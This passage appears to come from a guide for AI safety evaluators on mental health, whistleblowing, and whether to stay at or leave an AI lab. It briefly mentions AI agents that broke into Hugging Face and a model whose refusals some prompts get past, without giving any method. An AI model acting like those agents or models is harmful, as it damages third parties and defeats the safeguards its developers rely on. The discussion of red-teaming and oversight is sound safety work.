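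If an evaluator has promised her employer not to tell "any third party", that includes her therapist, unless the agreement or the law makes an exception. The therapist's duty of confidentiality limits what the therapist can repeat, but it doesn't release the evaluator from her promise. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of red-teamers, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) suggest that such agreements may not cover emotional experiences even when they cover the faults that testers find. That is plausible, but they cite no court ruling on it.

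In her launch week, the evaluator might want to say four things:

| What she might tell a therapist | How risky it is |
|---|---|
| "I can't sleep and I feel guilty all the time" | Hardly at all, since this is about her and not the company |
| "I recommended a delay and an executive overruled me" | A broad agreement might cover it, and it is what she most needs to talk about |
| "The new model comes out on Thursday" | Probably confidential, but she can leave out the date and the product |
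| The dozen messages that get past the model's refusals | Confidential and possibly dangerous, and no therapist needs them |

An employer could remove most of the doubt with a short written permission:

- Staff may discuss their work, their disagreements and the company's decisions with a doctor, therapist or lawyer of their choice, as far as treatment or advice requires it.
- The permission doesn't cover working attacks on a model, security details or instructions for making weapons.
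- Staff don't have to ask first or tell the company that they are in treatment.
- If the company pays, the provider sends it a yearly total without names or diagnoses, and no total at all when only a few people have used the service.

Pendse and colleagues report that content moderators in several studies avoided the counsellors their companies provided because they feared their employer would learn what they said.

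Professional confidentiality also has limits. In many places, therapists are allowed or required to tell someone if a person is in serious danger, and a court can sometimes demand their notes. An evaluator can ask about these limits in the first session. Secrecy laws may also bind people at a government institute. A manager can't waive those laws, so the institute may need to find counsellors with security clearance. Members of a peer group usually have no professional duty of confidentiality, and some may work for a rival.

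### Red-teamers and content reviewers

Some safety staff have to deal with disturbing material as well as the strain of making decisions about it. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a red-teamer may read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there talk, and ask the model for propaganda in that voice. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labour". Unlike content moderators, red-teamers help to produce the material they are exposed to.

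Knowing that it is only a test may not fully protect a red-teamer. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, as in much red-teaming.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, but people who spent more hours with the material slept worse, with a correlation of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours in one stretch. The difference between those figures could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Some red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the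 job, because success meant getting the model to produce something vile. One liked working from a prepared list of prompts because the ideas weren't their own.

Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72% used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers did. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough, and another said that wellbeing sessions weren't for vendors (workers employed by an outside contractor). The red-teamers also had less exposure, with a median of 15 hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 for most of the people surveyed. Not everyone finds the work distressing. Pendse and colleagues note that the red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

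The protections they propose come from four other professions:

| Profession | What red teams could copy |
|---|---|
| Actors | Step out of the role after each session ("de-roling"), and talk with colleagues about how it felt ("debriefing") |
| Therapists | Rotate people between different kinds of project |
| Conflict photographers | Learn one's own warning signs and limit exposure when they appear; employ an ombudsperson who knows the work |
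| Content moderators | Shrink images and mute sound; pay experienced workers to act as peer advocates; tell people what their findings changed |

For the evaluator, de-roling could mean doing all her adversarial work under a separate username in a separate chat program, and treating the character she plays as a different person. When she finishes, she logs out, goes for a walk and tells a colleague which parts of the session bothered her. She then works on something harmless before going home.

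Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy and didn't test any of this on red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues went a little further by showing their own recommendations to 14 workers in two one-hour workshops. The recommendations included honest job descriptions, adjustable tools, flexible support and a proper career path. The workers broadly approved, but only one, a volunteer, described themselves as an AI tester. Moral injury was among the problems the workers were least inclined to recognise, although the earlier interviews had linked it to red-teaming. Their approval also doesn't show that the recommendations would improve workers' wellbeing.

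The closest thing to a test of whether such support works is a study of content moderators described by Pendse and colleagues. Moderators who talked to colleagues, or who had mental health services available, were less distressed. Those who used the services weren't significantly less distressed, perhaps because the most distressed moderators were the most likely to use them. These findings suggest giving red-teamers paid time to talk to each other, but it would be a mistake to cancel counselling because of them.

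Rotating staff through disturbing work may not reduce the total harm. Suppose a team has to get through 60 hours of disturbing tests a week. Four people can do 15 hours each, or twelve people can do five. If every hour does the same harm, the total is the same but more people share it. Rotation reduces the total only if a person's fifteenth hour does more harm than their fifth. Conflict photographers assume something like this when they compare upsetting images to radiation, but nobody seems to have measured it for red-teamers. Automated testing would reduce the hours, although Pendse and colleagues warn that it may leave people with the strangest and most extreme cases.

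Team leaders should also assign tests carefully. Someone from a group that racists target may spot abuse that colleagues miss. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted such people on the team for that reason, but warned that reading repeated insults about oneself can do lasting harm. The team can ask for volunteers and let them stop without giving a reason.

All of these protections take time, and some workers in the workshops said attending events would reduce the production hours their employers measured them by. If a debrief doesn't count as work, the people with the heaviest load will skip it first.

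### When the helpers have a stake

Fleming describes critics who see workplace wellbeing schemes as social control that makes employees easier to manage, or as a way for a company to look caring whatever the results. Britain's Trades Union Congress has complained of "changing the worker, and not the workplace". A safety team might reasonably have the same suspicion if its company offered a meditation course the week after an executive overruled the team's report.

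Support from within the community has a different problem. The field is small, so the people providing support may have other ties to those they help. A facilitator may later review a participant's grant application, and a therapist who specialises in AI safety may also be treating a client's manager. Critics of the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, have complained that people often rely on the same group for research colleagues and mental health support. Someone who falls out with such a group can lose friends, work and support at the same time.

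The pressure to conform needn't be deliberate. Rethink Wellbeing reports that one in five participants in its 2024 course became more committed to effective altruism and none became less committed. It also describes keeping members as a possible benefit. The increase may mean only that people who feel better are more enthusiastic in general. But someone considering leaving the field should have at least one person to talk to who won't count her departure as a loss.

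An outside therapist is safer in this respect, though she may mistake a realistic fear for a delusion. Pendse and colleagues recommend both in-house staff who understand red-teaming and a clear separation between the employer and the care provider. A company can do both if the in-house person only helps people find support, keeps no notes about them and has no say in their promotion.

The most serious risk for safety work is that a company treats a justified objection as a symptom. Suppose the evaluator tells her manager that Thursday's release is dangerous and that she hasn't slept for a week. He kindly gives her the counselling service's number and suggests that she take Thursday and Friday off. That leaves nobody to argue for her finding on the day of the launch.

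Her manager should deal with her health and her report separately. He should offer her the counselling and the days off, and send the report to someone who knows nothing about her health and has to answer it in writing before the launch. If he doubts her judgement because she is exhausted, a colleague can rerun the test to check whether the model answers the dangerous request about a third of the time.

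## Deciding whether to stay, object or leave

The executive may answer the evaluator's report in writing and still release the model on Thursday. The evaluator then has to decide what to do about her job. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the best-known account of how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to improve it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

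Hirschman thought that departures can weaken objections from inside an organization, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained the loudest. But the threat of leaving can strengthen an objection, since an evaluator who would obviously never resign is easy to overrule.

He also pointed out that people can't escape some problems by leaving. Someone who dislikes a car maker can buy another brand and forget about it, but an evaluator who resigns still lives in the same world as the model.

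### Five options

| Option | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Her tests go on, and she still sees models before release | Nothing in pay or shares, but colleagues may take her silence for agreement |
| Object inside | It can change this release or the next one, and she can use confidential evidence | Goodwill, perhaps a promotion, occasionally the job. Little legal risk if she uses the proper channels |
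| Object publicly and stay | Outsiders learn what current staff think | Her managers' trust, and possibly her job and unvested shares. Legal risk if she reveals secrets |
| Leave quietly | She stops taking part and can rest | Salary, unvested shares and nearly all her influence. Little legal risk |
| Leave and speak | She may reach lawmakers and the public | All the costs of leaving quietly, plus publicity, some future jobs and perhaps a legal dispute |

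Objecting internally can be risky, even though it looks like the safe choice. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. CNN reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and denied that her firing was related to issues she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that everyone still at the company takes a message from this uncertainty.

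Two Anthropic employees objected publicly and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, posted similar views in a personal capacity. Neither criticized a particular release, and leaders of AI companies have said much the same about the danger. Their example is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an evaluator who publicly called a new release a mistake.

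Forfeited shares can be the largest cost of leaving. Companies usually grant shares in batches that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. In a hypothetical case, the evaluator gets a grant worth $400,000 every year, and each grant vests evenly over four years. Once she has had four grants, she would lose between $600,000 and $1 million in unvested shares whenever she resigned. She could spend ten years promising herself that she will leave after the next vesting date.

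### What people said when they left

Staff may resign because they are exhausted, disagree with a decision, or believe the whole enterprise is wrong. Well-known departures have happened for each of these reasons, though only some of the people who left worked on safety.

Hieu Pham, an engineer who built models at OpenAI and was not on its safety staff, left in February 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026) reports that he wrote that he was burnt out, to his own disbelief. He planned to seek treatment in Vietnam. The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout* reports that he also wrote that the work made him proud. A few weeks earlier, he had posted that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* listed the post among that month's warnings. But he gave burnout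 as his reason for leaving, so his departure shouldn't be read as a protest.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI the same month over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. She had helped shape how the company built and priced its models and had guided early safety policies. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she didn't think ads were immoral, but had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy." People had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. She suggested alternatives, including a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access and independent control of users' data.

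When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024, he wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" about its core priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). By August he was working for Anthropic (Fortune, 2024), so he evidently didn't object to working for a company that builds advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in spring 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability.

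Jacob Coxon had a broader objection, to private companies racing to build AI that improves itself, though he still calls AI in general useful. He wasn't safety staff either. He researched pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but expected the race to force companies to cut corners.

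Mrinank Sharma's case is the hardest to classify. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Anthropic told CNN that he did not run its wider safeguards work. In his resignation letter of February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and from a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which could describe moral distress, but he named no specific decision. Griffin reports in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* that he hoped to study poetry.

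Someone thinking of leaving can try to separate these reasons by asking what would make her stay. If a month of rest would be enough, she probably needs leave more than a new career. If she would stay once a particular decision was reversed, she can keep arguing against it or find an employer that decides such things differently. If neither change would keep her, moving to a rival won't help, because the rival is in the same race.

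### What changed afterwards

The clearest result followed Kokotajlo's departure. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. Within about a week of the first press reports on the terms, in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them. Because the change came so quickly and concerned the agreement he had refused to sign, it seems fair to give him and the reporters much of the credit.

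Coxon's influence is much harder to judge. According to Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Sam Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

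Much of this had begun without Coxon. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and members of Congress had introduced bills on advanced AI that month. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague announced their plan to ban superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist said he favoured slowing down. Nolan's article, published the day after the post, reports that OpenAI's listing had already slipped towards 2027. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or merely prompted the company to announce it.

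He probably did more to direct attention than to change plans. President Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires that week, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He had left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested.

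He kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" in November while admitting that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. The attention has taken a toll, although he says he feels "fine", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Anyone planning to leave and speak publicly can expect strangers to examine their finances.

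### What the law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

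Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because most of those laws protect people who report crimes or other breaches of the law. Releasing a model with a known weakness may break no law at all. Newer rules, and a few older ones, go further:

| Rule | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety staff at developers of the largest models who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
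| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even a legal one | Congress has not passed it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who report breaches of EU law, including its AI Act | A release can be dangerous without breaching any EU law |
| UK employment law | Workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger | Stricter conditions for telling the press, and no protection if telling is itself a crime |

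Whether SB 53 covers the evaluator depends on what the dangerous request was. Her report could easily meet the law's threshold if the model explains how to spread a disease, but not if it helps a man stalk his former wife, even though the former wife is in grave danger. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the evaluator or the problem, but it doesn't protect a post on X.

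The last limit in the table matters most to staff at a government institute. UK employment law does not protect a disclosure that breaks an official secrets law.

American whistleblower rules may change soon. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, tried and failed to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had also proposed adding similar protections to the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new members arrive in January will have to be reintroduced.

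Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace California's SB 53. The first draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A later version would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An evaluator relying on SB 53 should check that it still applies when she needs it.

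Going public also brings a company under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff would probably now be protected if they reported that the company had told investors it ran safety tests it had skipped. The Act wouldn't cover a complaint that tests were too short if the company had described them honestly.

Companies have internal channels too. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic promised that year, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. But if only three people ran the multi-message tests, the executive can guess who complained.

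Before the evaluator goes beyond the internal channel, she should pay for an hour with an employment lawyer whom the company didn't choose. She should bring her contract and any exit agreement. She shouldn't copy files first, because doing so could give the company a claim against her even if her warning is correct.

### Reasons to stay

An evaluator inside the company can test a model months before outsiders see it, and she knows which engineer to call when a fix fails. She spent years building her skill, and much of it concerns this company's models.

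Her leaving could also do harm beyond the loss of her own work. Suppose four of ten evaluators would report a serious fault even if the executive plainly didn't want to hear about it. If two evaluators chosen at random see each fault, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 67%. If two of the four outspoken evaluators leave and people who keep quiet replace them, the chance falls to 38%. This may have happened to some degree at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks there had left within several months.

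Staying to prevent something worse is a troubling argument because it becomes stronger as the company becomes worse. Hirschman noticed this in officials who stayed in governments whose policies they hated. The more dangerous the policy, the more they felt they had to remain. An evaluator who reasons this way would stay at a careless company and feel even more obliged to stay at a reckless one.

He also described how dissenters in the Johnson administration lost influence during the Vietnam War because their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and discounted them. For someone who stays to object, the number of decisions that changed is therefore a better measure of influence than the number of meetings in which she spoke.

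### Reasons to leave

Staff who believe their employer is doing something badly wrong may not want to help it, even if a less careful person would replace them. That is a serious reason to leave, but they should first test the belief by explaining it to someone who disagrees.

Leaving can also make a warning more credible. Sceptics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon could answer that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But after leaving, a person soon knows less than the people who stayed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was struck that Hubinger, who was responsible for the work, had described its state so bleakly in his reply to Coxon. Coxon's warning would have been weaker without that reply from someone who still had the job.

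Health is the least controversial reason to leave. Nobody is obliged to sacrifice their health for an employer, and a person who can't recover while in a job should leave it. But resigning is hard to reverse, and in the United States it can also end the health insurance that pays for treatment. If sick leave is available, it is usually better to take it before deciding about the job. Dreading the job after two months of rest is better evidence that it's time to leave than dreading it during launch week.

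### Conditions written in advance

People adjust to bad conditions a little at a time. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles and worried about the later ones, because the business would reward breaking them. An evaluator may accept a dropped test in March, an edited summary in June and a hidden finding in October, although she would have resigned if all three had happened in one week. Carlsmith's public pledge to leave Anthropic under certain conditions is one safeguard against this. A private page can do much the same:

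1. **Write down the events that would make her object, and those that would make her leave.** Each should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether it has happened. "If the company stops caring about safety" fails this test.
2. **Give the page to someone outside the company** who owns none of its shares and will tell her when she is making excuses. It should contain no confidential details.
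3. **Set a review date.** On that day she compares the company with how it was when she wrote the page, not with how it was last month. She may change a condition only then, and has to explain why to the person holding the page.
4. **Don't decide to resign while exhausted.** She waits until she has had two weeks of ordinary sleep. Reporting a fault before Thursday can't wait that long, and doesn't need to, because a report doesn't commit her to leaving.

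An employee who writes down the conditions under which she would leave needs to be able to leave if they are met. Six months of living costs in savings would help. If she is a foreign employee on an American H-1B visa, she will usually have at most 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, so she should speak to an immigration lawyer before writing down her conditions.

Someone who doesn't want to leave can set conditions for leaving so strict that nothing ever meets them, and someone who is angry can set them so loose that an ordinary disagreement does. The outside reader should ask how often each event happened in the past year. If one happened five times, either the staff member chose the wrong event or her condition for leaving has already been met.

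Three months after the launch, when the evaluator has been sleeping well, she writes this:

| If this happens | I will |
|---|---|
| An executive overrules me and gives written reasons | Carry on, and check later whether he was right |
| Executives overrule me twice in a year without written reasons | Take both cases to the board's safety committee, and leave if it gives no reasons within 30 days |
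| Someone changes or hides one of my findings | Report it that day, and leave if nobody corrects it within 30 days |
| I soften a report to protect my position | Correct it, and look for another job if I do it again |
| None of my findings changes a decision in a year | Look for work where they might |

She gives the page to a former colleague who now teaches at a university and sets 1 July as the review date. In March an executive drops her tests in other languages without giving a reason, and she notes the date and carries on.

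At eleven one night in April, during another launch, she finds that a summary for the board describes a fault as "occasional", although the model had failed in one attempt out of three. She drafts a resignation letter and a long post for X. Then she looks at the page, reports the change and goes to bed. The product manager who wrote the summary had been trying to fit it on one slide, and he corrects it two days later.

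On 1 June an executive overrules her again without giving a reason, and she sends both cases to the committee the same day. By 1 July she has received only an acknowledgement. She tells her friend that the committee is busy, that the new model is better than the last one, and that $100,000 of her shares will vest in September. Her friend reads the second row back to her.

She set her limit at two unexplained decisions when she was rested and had no launch to worry about. Another evaluator might reasonably have allowed four, but nothing she has learned since makes two look unreasonable, so she gives notice. Her lawyer gets a ban on criticism removed from the exit agreement, and she publishes a short account of the two decisions and the committee's silence. She leaves out the wording of her attacks because the model may still answer them.

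## Acting with colleagues across companies

The evaluator stopped taking part in her company's releases when she resigned, but the company and its rival will still release their next models. One person can't change the conditions that every company in a race responds to, and usually one company can't either. Employees from different companies sometimes can if they act together.

### What a group can change

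When one of four equal companies delays and half its users switch to rivals with the same fault, the number of people exposed falls by only an eighth. If all four delay, it falls to zero, a reduction eight times as large.

Whether two rival companies can agree to delay a release depends on what each of them wants. On an invented scale, a company scores 3 if both wait, 2 if both release, and 0 if it waits alone and loses its customers. Its score for releasing while the rival waits matters most, and might be 2.5 if its leaders would rather be safe than ahead. They should then wait whenever they think the rival is more than 80% likely to wait. If both companies put the chance at 50%, both release, although each would have preferred that both wait.

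If being first is worth 4, releasing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers.

Employees can do more when company leaders would wait if they were sure their rivals would too, because staff at both companies can help reassure them by showing that they also want to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance isn't enough. Someone has to penalise companies that release early, and staff would need a government to do that. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people say, given that several of the people in the race call AI a huge and imminent risk themselves. If they mean it, their companies should be closer to the case where reassurance is enough.

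### Whether it helps the people who take part

Klar and Kasser (2009), in *Some Benefits of Being an Activist*, found that activists reported higher wellbeing than other people in two surveys. Happier people may be more likely to become activists, so Klar and Kasser also ran an experiment with 296 students. Some wrote to the college cafeteria about the ethics of its food, some wrote about things like its taste, and the rest wrote nothing. Overall wellbeing barely differed between the groups, but students who wrote about ethics felt more energetic than those who wrote about things like taste.

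*Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), a study of 284 students, is closer to the situation of safety staff. Students who worried more about the climate tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, but not among those who acted individually. That fits the Finnish finding that environmental behaviour alone can increase distress, though both results are correlations.

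Failure doesn't always discourage people. Tausch and Becker (2013) questioned 98 German students before and after tuition-fee protests that produced one success and one failure. Students who felt proud of the success believed more strongly in what the group could achieve, which made them more willing to protest again. Those who were angry about the failure were also more willing. But people can be willing to protest again and still feel unwell, and an evaluator could stay angry for years while burning out.

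Nobody seems to have studied how acting with colleagues across companies affects AI safety staff. The evidence suggests that joining colleagues might lift someone's mood a little but is unlikely to cure burnout.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

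Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

All 1,134 people who had signed at launch worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

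| Employer | Signatures at launch | Estimated share of staff who had signed that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The shares are rough because they come from slightly later counts and from staff numbers on LinkedIn. They are also weak evidence of what employees who didn't sign thought, since many may not have heard of the statement before it came out. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jacob Coxon signed too, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

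The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. They could all sign because they were asking for the ability to slow down and didn't have to agree on when to use it.

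John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Two evaluators at rival companies may each want a delay while believing people at the other's company would dismiss the idea. A public list of names makes that belief harder to hold.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

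### What companies did next

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

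1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

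Dario Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step of the plan. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

The consultancy Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

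The arrangement with the nonprofit METR looks more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Groups in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need permission to publish. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI named its own outside assessors, who have narrower access than Altman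 had promised.

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent evaluations (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. In the scoring above, where being first is worth 4, a company would wait only if embarrassment lowered its score by more than a point.

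In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit self-improving AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily.

It is hard to say how much of this the July statement caused. Amodei borrowed its title for his essay, but he said he changed his mind because of the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. The statement may have helped mostly by showing him that rivals' senior staff would agree.

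### What governments did next

The signatories had addressed their request to the US government, and President Trump rejected slowing down, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The US agency that tests advanced AI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The agency could hardly develop the tools the signatories wanted on that budget.

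Some politicians were more receptive. Those who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The United States also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

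On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. His aims include human control of AI and checks by independent experts (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He will have to persuade the G20's members to change direction, because in September they unanimously backed American guidelines for lighter regulation (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

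Four months after the statement, companies had given some outsiders access, but no government seemed to have started the international effort the signatories wanted.

### The atomic scientists

Scientists in Chicago who worked on the atomic bomb tried twice in 1945 to influence how the United States used it. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan, warning that it would make an arms race more likely. Its members wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. But four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

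In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves's staff delayed it, and Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could argue in public. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They failed to get international control of nuclear weapons, which many of them cared about more.

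From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash conferences. Many historians think the meetings helped prepare the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests because countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that AI poses a similar problem, since a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. If so, safety staff at rival companies might help most by working out how to tell them apart. The July signatories asked for technical tools as well as rules, and many of them have the skills to build these tools. But the treaty came 18 years after the Franck committee's report, and many people in AI safety don't expect to have that long.

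### Project Maven

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked Google to cancel its part in the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

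The protest worked within months, probably because the employees were asking their own employer to give up one fairly small contract, and Google needed them more than it needed the contract. Szilard's group did not have this kind of leverage over Truman.

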